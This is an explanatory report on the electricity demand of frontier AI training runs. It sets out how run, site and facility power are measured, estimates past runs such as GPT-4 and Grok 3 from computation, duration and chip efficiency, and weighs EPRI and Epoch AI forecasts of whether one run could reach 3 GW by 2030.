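# Whether one AI training run can draw several gigawatts by 2030

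## What a training run is and how its power is counted

A training run is the computation that produces one artificial intelligence (AI) model. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Computer chips feed data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a significant share of the internet. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. One training run includes every stage up to the finished model.

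A training run uses a lot of electricity because it requires so much arithmetic. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent run at about 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, the run would take about 400 million years. Developers finish in months by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. The chips split the data and the model between them and exchange results throughout the run, so they all need electricity at the same time.

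### Megawatts, gigawatts and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, converts Seattle's annual use of about 9 million megawatt-hours of energy to an average power of 1 GW. The largest power plant in the United States can generate around 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky. A 3 GW training run would draw three times Seattle's average power and take more than two fifths of that plant's output.

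Many recent runs have lasted close to 100 days. At a steady 3 GW, a run of that length would use 7.2 million megawatt-hours, four fifths of the electricity Seattle uses in a year. If the developer spread the same computation over 200 days on half as many chips, the run would use about the same energy but draw half the power. Power is usually harder to supply than energy, because plants, lines and transformers must handle the highest load, however briefly it lasts.

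### The run, the site and the fleet

Suppose a company has data centers with a combined capacity of 6 GW. One campus accounts for 1.5 GW, and the company is training a new model there on chips that need 0.6 GW, including their share of servers, networking and cooling. The run power is 0.6 GW, the site power is 1.5 GW and the fleet power is 6 GW. The other 0.9 GW on the campus might supply chips that answer users' questions or train smaller models. A newspaper report of a "1.5 GW training campus" would be right about the campus, but a reader who took 1.5 GW as the run power would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

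The same confusion arises with real figures. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's model Grok 3 drew 110 MW in training. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) wrote with Epoch AI, instead gives the peak capacity of the Memphis data center where xAI trained it, about 150 MW, which is more than a third higher. EPRI warns that a run may not fill its data center, and that companies may build larger than they need to keep their options open. For example, Amazon and Anthropic's planned 2 GW campus could reportedly support a single enormous run, but Amazon may use it for other work if runs of that size prove unnecessary.

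Site power is also much easier for outsiders to find out than the power of a run. Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images of cooling equipment, from building and air-quality permits, and from company statements. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that who uses the chips inside is often secret, even where the analysis of the building is good. Most gigawatt figures in public discussion therefore describe sites, many of them unfinished, and readers have to infer how much power a run draws.

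### From the chip to the whole facility

GPUs take about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center. Epoch AI worked out where the rest goes in a facility full of Nvidia's GB200 systems running at their peak. For every 1,000 watts of GPU power, the servers use another 530 watts for ordinary processors, internal connections and storage. Network switches and the machines that manage the servers add 14 percent, bringing the total to about 1,740 watts. This is IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40 percent to the IT power, so the facility power is about 2,440 watts, or 2.44 times the GPU power.

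The last factor, facility power divided by IT power, is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. It depends on the climate, the cooling system, the operator, and whether it is measured at the hottest, busiest moment or over a whole year. For peak conditions, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at "hyperscalers", the very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere unless it has better evidence. Google's yearly average for 2025 was 1.09. A run with 3 GW of facility power has 2.5 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, and 2.1 GW at 1.4.

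Published figures do not always make clear whether they count IT power alone or include cooling. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center of "150 MW" with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. According to the paper, it has five buildings with twelve main switchboards each, and each switchboard can carry around 3 MW, including cooling, for a total of about 180 MW. The 150 MW figure is probably IT power, because it matches sixty switchboards at 2.5 MW each, the IT power that Meta used to plan for per board.

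Switching from facility power to IT power can also make a site's planned capacity appear to shrink. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to need 3.3 GW. Its database tracked facility power at the time, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains. A year later Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the same campus at 2,263 MW of IT power. That corresponds to between 2.7 and 3.2 GW of facility power, so the switch accounts for much of the apparent reduction. Epoch AI also estimates that four in five of its IT figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin of error as wide as the gap between IT and facility power.

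### Peak capacity and average draw

Manufacturers give each chip and server a rated power, the most it should draw, but actual consumption is lower. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published readings from training benchmarks on larger groups of servers. Each server held eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and was rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Even the most demanding training work averaged no more than 76 percent of that. None of these tests came near the size of a frontier run, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

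Some operators deliberately run their chips below their rated power. Meta's engineers wanted to get the most training from a fixed amount of power. A GB200 GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, but lowering its power limit reduces its speed proportionally less than its power, and the power saved can run additional chips. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that the cluster would train fastest with each GPU at 80 percent of its maximum power. Multiplying Meta's chip count by the data sheet figure would therefore overestimate the power of a run there.

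Whole sites also draw less than their capacity, since some halls stand empty and some machines are idle. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects giant data centers to use between 50 and 80 percent of their power capacity. Their load is still steady. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs half a year of power demand from a fleet of 155,410 GPUs that did a mixture of work, and finds an average of 56 MW, 82 percent of the maximum. Part of the gap between the average and the maximum arose because the fleet grew by 39 percent over the period. Within a single day, demand moved by about 6 percent. Seattle's power demand, by comparison, averages 1 GW and peaks at about 1.7 GW.

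The electricity system has to provide for peak demand. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that data center operators usually contract with utilities for the maximum their facility could theoretically draw, even though average use is lower. EPRI's forecasts for training runs likewise use the data center's peak demand, including cooling and other infrastructure. Epoch AI's database of individual models uses nearly the same measure. The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the number of chips by their rated power, by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by a PUE that reaches 1.08 in 2025. The last two factors multiply to 1.97, compared with 2.44 in the GB200 breakdown, so using the older factors can make the estimate for the same run about a fifth lower.

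The table below compares the measures for a single run with a peak facility power of 3 GW. It uses the GB200 breakdown and, for the average, assumes that the whole facility runs at 76 percent of its peak.

| Measure | The same run | Where a reader is likely to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak facility power | 3.0 GW | EPRI's forecasts |
| Average facility draw | 2.3 GW | Studies of measured consumption |
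| Peak IT power | 2.1 GW | Epoch AI's current ranking of sites |
| Rated power of the GPUs alone | 1.2 GW | Chip makers' data sheets |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 2.4. The power of the largest runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year, so confusing the measures in those two rows can put a milestone's date off by about a year.

### The exact question

The question is whether a developer will have a single training run that reaches a peak facility power of 3 GW or more by December 31, 2030. The run need not have finished by then, and the developer need not have released the model. The threshold is 20 to 30 times the 100 to 150 MW that EPRI gives for the largest runs of early 2025, and a little below the low end of its forecast of 4 to 16 GW for 2030.

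A run may occupy more than one site. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 in several data centers across more than one metropolitan area. If chips in different places update the same model, their power counts together. Training separate models on two campuses counts as two runs, even if one company owns both campuses and starts both runs on the same day. The power levels of successive stages are not added together, so a developer that pretrains a model at 2 GW on one campus and later moves it to another for reinforcement learning at 2 GW has a 2 GW run.

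Reinforcement learning makes the boundary harder to draw. The chips that produce the model's attempts do the same kind of work as chips that answer users, and they may be separate from the chips that adjust the parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers the similar problem of how regulators should count the computation behind a model. It recommends including all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exceptions. It also concedes that the line has blurred, because models now learn from data that other models wrote and from self-play, in which a model generates its own training material.

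Their count accumulates over a model's whole development, whereas power is measured at a single moment. Applied to power, the principle includes the chips that generate attempts while the model is learning from them, wherever those chips are. It excludes chips that generated training data months earlier and are now used for other work. It also excludes the experiments that precede a run and chips that serve customers, even if the developer later trains on some of the conversations. This definition is fairly generous, because a developer could reach 3 GW with a large part of the power in chips that only generate text, which is easier to build than a 3 GW pretraining cluster.

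### Where things stand in December 2026

No published estimate for a single run comes near 3 GW. The highest figure in Epoch AI's table, whose entries end in September 2025, is 110 MW for Grok 3, from February 2025. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, still showed a record of just over 100 MW in August 2026. The true record is probably higher, because an estimate requires the type and number of chips, which developers often don't disclose.

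Sites have since grown much larger. As of November 2026, the largest that Epoch AI tracks is Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, or roughly 1.2 GW of facility power. xAI's Colossus 2 is second, with 946 MW of IT power. The largest planned site on the list is Fairwater in Wisconsin, due for completion in 2028. A run that used all of Fairwater could draw at most about 2.7 GW, given the 1.2 ratio of facility power to IT power that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. But the list mostly covers only the next two or three years, so it omits most campuses that might open in 2029 or 2030.

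## Calculating a run's power from computation, time and efficiency

Developers rarely publish the power of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it from the amount of arithmetic, the length of the run and the efficiency of the chips:

power = total FLOP / (duration × FLOP per joule at rated speed × utilization)

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Duration is the length of the run in seconds. A joule is the energy one watt delivers in one second, so FLOP per joule is a chip's rated speed, in FLOP per second, divided by the watts needed to run it. If those watts include the chip's share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, the formula gives facility power. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that training achieves, typically 30 to 40 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for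 data from memory or other chips. Dividing FLOP by seconds and by FLOP per joule gives joules per second, or watts.

### Two worked examples

EPRI estimates that training Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP over about 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds. The chips therefore had to complete about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, so at 40 percent utilization it completes 4 × 10^14, and the run needed about 96,000 of them. In a large cluster, each H100 draws around 1,500 watts including overheads, which gives 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule at its rated speed and a total of about 145 MW for the run.

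That is close to the 100,000 chips and 150 MW that EPRI reports for xAI's Memphis data center. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's FLOP partly from the available chips and the training time. The result also depends heavily on utilization. At 30 percent, the same run would have needed 129,000 chips and 193 MW.

The second example, from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, is a far larger, hypothetical run that draws 10 GW. It uses Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 GPUs and take 132 kilowatts each. Epoch AI adds 10 percent for other computing equipment and multiplies by a PUE of 1.35 to get 196 kilowatts per rack. Ten gigawatts can therefore supply about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Each rack is rated at 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, so all the racks together are rated at nearly 2 × 10^22 FLOP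 per second. At 30 percent utilization, they would complete about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the computation behind Grok 4, xAI's next model.

The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the total computation the same.

| Assumption | Power of the run |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's original case | 10 GW |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 5 GW |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 20 GW |
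| 4-bit numbers, if they double the speed again | 5 GW |
| 40 percent utilization instead of 30 | 7.5 GW |
| PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.35 | 8.9 GW |

A developer that doubled the duration and gained the full benefit of 4-bit numbers would need only 2.5 GW, so a run with a hundred times Grok 4's computation could stay under the 3 GW threshold. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 3 GW of GB200 racks running for 100 days would complete about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 30 times Grok 4's total.

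### Estimating the total FLOP

If the estimate of total FLOP is twice too high, the calculated power will be too. The most reliable way to estimate the total is to count the operations. A language model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The 10 GW run could train a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

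If the developer hasn't published those numbers, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilization. For some models even the chips are unknown, and Epoch AI infers the FLOP from benchmark scores. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested this method on models whose computation was known. For GPT-4.5, the method gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while EPRI suggested around 2 × 10^26, about three times as much, based on OpenAI's remark that the model was a new order of magnitude in computation.

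Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating text, which usually keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy than pretraining does. If utilization in this stage is 10 percent instead of 30, each FLOP needs three times as much chip time, and finishing on schedule takes three times the power. A run with a modest FLOP count can therefore draw a lot of power if reinforcement learning makes up a large part of it.

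### More efficient chips

EPRI gives two estimates of how fast AI chips improve. In a set of nine widely used chips released since 2019, FLOP per joule rose by 40 percent a year, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60 percent. In a broader set of 47 graphics processors from 2010 to 2023, it rose by 26 percent a year, with an interval of 23 to 29 percent. The broader set gives a more precise average, but the nine chips are more like the ones frontier developers buy. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies efficiency by 3.2 and the faster one by 5.4. A 2030 run that would draw 5 GW at the slower rate would draw about 3 GW at the faster one, so this uncertainty alone could determine whether a run reaches the threshold.

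Nvidia's step from the H100 to the B200 fits the slower trend better. Rated power rose from 700 to 1,000 watts and speed rose by 127 percent, so the B200 is about 60 percent more efficient. The chips are two years apart, which makes the efficiency gain 27 percent a year. The sixth generation of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, is 67 percent more efficient than the v5e, which came out little more than a year earlier.

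The B200 generation's efficiency gain may be smaller across a whole facility. With 16-bit numbers, the racks in the 10 GW example deliver about 9.2 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, only 38 percent more than the H100 figure used for Grok 3. This is partly because GB200 systems run each GPU at up to 1,200 watts, where it is less efficient. The two calculations also make different assumptions about servers and cooling.

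In 2026 Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still put the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year. On the two trends, a chip that enters service at the end of 2026 should deliver 1.6 to 2 times as many FLOP per joule as the B200, which first shipped in late 2024. That range can be tested against Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Physical limits are unlikely to stop the improvement by 2030. EPRI cites an estimate that today's type of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient, and even a 50-fold gain would take ten years at 50 percent a year.

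### Lower-precision numbers

Chips store each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. Shorter numbers need simpler circuits and less movement of data, so halving their length lets a chip process roughly twice as many per second for the same power. In theory, training Grok 3 with 8-bit numbers would have taken about 72 MW instead of 145 MW.

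In practice the saving is smaller, because rounding errors can spoil training and some steps have to stay at higher precision. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the chips calculate in 8-bit but exchange their updates to the model in 16-bit. Suppose a developer moves to 4-bit and doubles the speed of steps that took 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent take as long as before, so the whole run is 1.67 times as fast.

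Most of the models that EPRI reviewed in August 2025 had been trained in 16-bit precision, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8-bit. In EPRI's slower scenario, efficiency improves by 33 percent a year, the average of the two chip trends. If the industry also moves to 8-bit over five years and the switch doubles efficiency, the rate rises to 52 percent.

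Such a gain can't recur indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, lower precision reduced the power needed for a given amount of training computation eightfold over ten years, compared with a twelvefold gain from better hardware. But a developer that already trains in 8-bit can halve precision only once more, to 4-bit, before reaching 2-bit numbers, which can take just four values. Lower precision also doesn't have to reduce power. A developer with a finished data center can keep every chip running and do more training instead, which EPRI warns may well happen.

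### How long a run can last

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for about 90, and Grok 3 took perhaps 120. The longest disclosed run among recent large models lasted 180 days and drew only about 3 MW, when the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B.

EPRI reports that training times have grown 26 percent a year for notable models since 2010 and about 50 percent a year for frontier models since 2018. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 40 percent a year from 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Even at 26 percent, a typical run would lengthen from 100 days to 400 in six years.

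There is an economic reason to expect the growth to stop before then. A developer that starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods of the starting date, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the limit lies. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget that wants the best possible model by a deadline T and must choose a starting date S. The computing speed that the budget can buy grows exponentially at a rate g, so at the starting date it is

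H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS)

The run lasts T − S, and the total computation by the deadline is H(S) × (T − S). Starting earlier lengthens the run but lowers H(S). Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best length is 1/g. At that length, waiting another day for better chips adds as much computation as losing a day of training removes.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grew at a rate of 0.281 a year, which limits a run to 3.6 years. They estimated that training methods also improve, at a rate of 0.541 a year, so later runs get more from each FLOP. The two rates add up to 0.822, which lowers the limit to between 14 and 15 months. If budgets also grow and the developer has to buy all its chips at the start, the benefit of waiting is greater, and the best length is 6.5 months. A developer that can add new chips during the run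 has less reason to wait, and a calculation added in May 2026 gives a best length of 10.2 months for that case.

Epoch AI has since updated the rates, estimating that each year better methods cut the computation needed for a given result threefold and the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. With those figures the limit is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If durations keep growing at 40 percent a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

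At these rates, the benefit of a longer run shrinks quickly. To meet the same deadline, a 200-day run has to start 100 days earlier than a 100-day run, with chips and methods that are together about a third less effective. It ends up with 36 percent more effective computation instead of twice as much. A 400-day run would end up with 7 percent less than the 200-day run.

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the best run length matters even if developers don't work toward fixed deadlines, because many developers start runs at different times, and in any quarter the most heavily trained new model will tend to come from the one whose run was closest to that length. A bigger weakness is that the rate at which methods improve is uncertain. The 2022 estimate came from image recognition, where the computation needed for the same result fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's newer estimate is threefold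 a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. The argument also assumes that a developer can't change its methods during a run. A company that keeps extending an existing model with new rounds of reinforcement learning can adopt some improvements as they arrive, so it may have reason to train for longer.

Equipment failures, mistakes that force developers to discard work, and competitors' releases of new models every few months also favor shorter runs. An 8.6-month run is about 2.6 times as long as a 100-day one, so a developer willing to train up to that limit could do the work of a 3 GW, 100-day run with about 1.15 GW. Lengthening the run is the most important way for a developer short of power to avoid a multi-gigawatt run, but once durations stop growing, further growth in computation has to come from more chips, better chips or higher utilization.

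### Utilization, servers and cooling

In Epoch AI's database, large runs achieved between 17 and 55 percent of their chips' rated speed, and GPT-4 achieved about 34 percent. EPRI found no clear trend over time. Engineers keep improving the software, but larger clusters spend more time passing data between chips, and the two effects roughly cancel. Raising the share from 40 percent to 55 percent, the top of the range, would cut a run's power by 27 percent. Raising it to 100 percent would cut power by 60 percent, but no large run has come near that.

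A chip that achieves a third of its rated speed still draws far more than a third of its rated power, because moving data and waiting for it also use energy. Even so, H100 servers stay well below their rated power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that an H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts drew at most 8.4 kilowatts when its processors were pushed as hard as possible, so an estimate based on rated power may exceed the true peak by about a fifth.

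The equipment around the chips offers more room for savings than the cooling does. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but including its share of the server raises that to 1,275 watts, and including the rest of a large cluster raises it to about 1,500. Engineers can't eliminate all of this overhead, because the chips need memory, processors and switches to work together. Eliminating it would halve the power, which EPRI equates to two or three years of normal progress in chips. Cooling and electrical losses are already small at the best sites, and the industry's average PUE fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. Since PUE can't go below 1, Google could save at most about 9 percent and less efficient hyperscalers around 20 percent.

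### The record from GPT-3 to Grok 4

The table below gives the published estimates for five well-known models. Epoch AI's power figures cover the chips, while EPRI's cover whole clusters or data centers.

| Model | Release | Total FLOP | Power, Epoch AI | Power, EPRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.8 MW | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 19 MW | 22 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 22 MW | – |
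| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 | 110 MW | 150 MW |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | – | 150 MW |

The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. OpenAI has never disclosed how it trained GPT-4. The usual figures, about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, rest on leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, so Epoch AI's method gives about 20 MW. Epoch AI classes its estimate of GPT-4's FLOP as speculative, meaning it could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is much firmer, because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice as much computation as training GPT-4 at about the same power, mainly because Meta had H100s.

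The 110 and 150 MW estimates for Grok 3 differ in the number of chips as well as the overheads. In Epoch AI's formula, each H100 accounts for about 1,380 watts, so 110 MW corresponds to roughly 80,000 chips, while EPRI's figure is based on 100,000.

The formula also shows why power rose between GPT-4 and Grok 3. Total FLOP grew about 19-fold. Grok 3's run was about 1.3 times as long, its chips delivered about 1.7 times as many FLOP per joule, and the worked example above assumes a utilization about 1.2 times as high. Dividing 19 by these three factors gives an increase in power of about 7.5 times, from 20 MW to 150 MW.

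Grok 4's power is the hardest to calculate. Epoch AI estimates, largely by scaling up what it knew about Grok 3, that the training took 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It assumes a peak of about 1,700 watts per chip and an average of three quarters of that. The power also depends on how many chips xAI used. With 100,000 chips, the work would have taken 103 days at a peak of about 170 MW. By May 2025 xAI had expanded the Memphis site to 200,000 chips, and if it used all of them, the work would have taken 51 days at about 340 MW. EPRI says it isn't clear how many chips were running when xAI trained Grok 4, so the true record for a training run's power may be twice the published one.

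The estimates for Grok 4 aren't fully consistent either. At full rated speed in 16-bit, 246 million hours of H100 time would yield 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimated total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore implies 56 percent utilization, just above the highest value in Epoch AI's database. Either one of the estimates is inaccurate, or xAI did some of the training in 8-bit.

In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though developers could have exceeded it well before then. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta could complete the equivalent of 23 GPT-4 runs every month. That is about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much computation as Grok 4 used. Training one model on the whole campus for 100 days would have used about three times as much as Grok 4.

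## Forecasts for the largest run in 2030

Computation, duration and chip efficiency have each grown at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can project them forward and calculate how much power future runs would draw. The best-known forecast of this kind, in EPRI's white paper of August 2025, is that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Other forecasts are based on the growth of computing clusters, the electricity that might be available, or a developer's own expectations, and some describe whole clusters rather than single runs.

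### From three growth rates to 4 to 16 GW

EPRI rewrites the power formula in terms of yearly growth:

power growth = computation growth / (duration growth × efficiency growth)

Suppose that each year computation grows fourfold, runs get 26 percent longer and chips get 40 percent more efficient. Power then grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27, a year. Epoch AI found similar growth, 2.2-fold a year, by estimating the power of past runs directly.

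EPRI assumes that computation will grow 4.2-fold a year through 2030, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. It assumes that efficiency will improve by 33 to 52 percent a year, where the higher figure includes a switch to 8-bit numbers. It has duration growing by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because competitors could overtake a very long run. With the middle values, power grows about 2.6-fold a year. This is faster than past growth mainly because EPRI assumes that duration will grow more slowly than before.

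The range comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each of the three growth rates, applies the formula, and repeats this many times. The median result was 2.6-fold growth, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Combining the fastest computation growth with the slowest growth in efficiency and duration would give 3.3, and the opposite combination would give 2.0, but random draws rarely produce either.

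If each of the three input ranges is a 90 percent interval, a short calculation reproduces the published range of 2.2 to 2.9, and growth in computation accounts for nearly four fifths of the variance. But the interval for that growth, 3.6 to 4.9, only describes how precisely researchers could measure past growth. It leaves out the chance that growth slows because larger models stop being worthwhile or developers run out of money, so the real uncertainty about 2030 is wider than the simulated range.

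### The starting point and the date

To get a starting value for early 2025, EPRI's white paper fits a trend to models that ranked among the top five in computation when they came out, because the record-holding runs alone would have given very few data points. It then shifts the trend line upward to represent the largest runs, so that about 80% of the models fall below it. The adjusted trend reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025, about half the 150 MW that EPRI gives for Grok 3.

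Five years of growth from 80 MW gives 4.1 GW at 2.2× a year and 16.4 GW at 2.9× a year. These results closely match the published range of 4 to 16 GW, so that range describes the start of 2030. The table below extends the calculation to other dates. Its top row uses a slower growth rate, based on direct measurements of the power of large AI computing clusters in an appendix to the white paper.

| Yearly power growth | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
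|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95-fold (trend in clusters) | 0.3 GW | 0.6 GW | 2.3 GW | 4.4 GW |
| 2.2-fold (10th percentile) | 0.4 GW | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW | 9.1 GW |
| 2.6-fold (median) | 0.5 GW | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW | 25 GW |
| 2.9-fold (90th percentile) | 0.7 GW | 2.0 GW | 16 GW | 48 GW |

The low end of the forecast more than doubles between the start and end of 2030, and the high end nearly triples. In the top row, the largest run is below 3 GW in January 2030 and above it by December, so whether it reaches 3 GW "by 2030" depends on which date is meant. The largest run passes 3 GW in late 2028 at the median growth rate and in the summer of 2029 at the 10th percentile. Starting from 80 MW, it would have to grow 1.83-fold a year to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030.

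The choice of starting value has a similar effect. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would raise the forecast for January 2030 to between 8 and 31 GW. One argument for the lower starting value is that a single record can be far ahead of the trend and the next one may not be. However, this forecast is for the largest run, and the adjusted trend was already too low for the largest run of early 2025.

The bottom right of the table suggests that the trend cannot continue. EPRI projects a little over 100 GW of AI data center capacity worldwide by 2030, so a 48 GW run would use nearly half of it. Even 16 GW is more than half the average power that all US data centers used in 2023, and over 1 percent of US generating capacity.

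### Problems with the forecast

The simulation draws the three growth rates independently, although they affect each other, as EPRI acknowledges for duration. If runs stop getting longer, developers can build clusters faster to keep computation growing 4.2-fold, which raises power growth to about 2.6-fold. Or they can keep building clusters at the old pace and accept less computation.

Under the second option, if power keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, efficiency improves by 42 percent and duration grows by 15 percent, computation grows 3.6-fold a year. This rate is within the confidence interval for past growth, so developers could take this option without an obvious break in the trend. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, and considers either option possible once duration reaches its limit, around 2027. Because of this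 uncertainty, it also presents a simple continuation of the 2.2-fold trend, which matches the low end of the simulated range.

Efficiency raises the same difficulty, because developers may use more efficient chips to do more training. A breakthrough in efficiency could then speed up the growth of training computation without changing how much power a run draws.

EPRI defends the approach by arguing that computation has grown at a stable rate despite large changes in the industry. Something other than hardware may determine that rate. A larger run also needs more training data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare even if much better chips suddenly become available.

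It is harder to tell whether the 4.2-fold growth will last. The trend continued through the shift from image recognition to language models around 2020, even as better training methods steadily reduced the computation needed. After DeepSeek matched leading American models with about a tenth of the computation, every large US cloud company still announced a substantial increase in AI investment for 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need more computation when people use them, but they also improve with more reinforcement learning during training. However, the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and EPRI expects computation growth to slow at some point, "almost certainly by the 2030s". A slowdown in 2029 would affect the forecast much less than one in 2026.

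The forecast also leaves out limits on supply, so its range is essentially an estimate of how much power developers would want if past trends continued. EPRI considers it unclear whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030, even if spread over several sites. Epoch AI considers the low end consistent with the multi-gigawatt data centers companies had already announced, but is less sure about the high end.

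### What supply would allow

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines the supply side and concludes that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used for Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100 chips needed about 27 MW including overheads. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects hardware to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 did, or 6 GW.

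The conversion from FLOP to power depends heavily on the assumed run length and hardware efficiency. With the GB200 racks and 100-day run from the earlier worked example, 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 40 GW. The study assumes a run more than twice as long, on hardware more than three times as efficient.

Epoch AI examined four possible limits on computation and estimated the largest run that each would allow in 2030.

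| Limit | Largest feasible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread across US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Production of AI chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The last limit exists because a model has to process data in a sequence of steps, and adding chips can't shorten every step. In the study's forecast, developers reach the power limit first, followed by the chip limit. At the efficiency and duration assumed in the 6 GW estimate, a 3 GW run would complete about 10^29 FLOP. The low estimates for power and data both fall short of that, and the low estimate for chips only just reaches it. A 3 GW run is likely on these figures, but Epoch AI's more pessimistic assumptions would rule it out or leave too little data to make it worthwhile.

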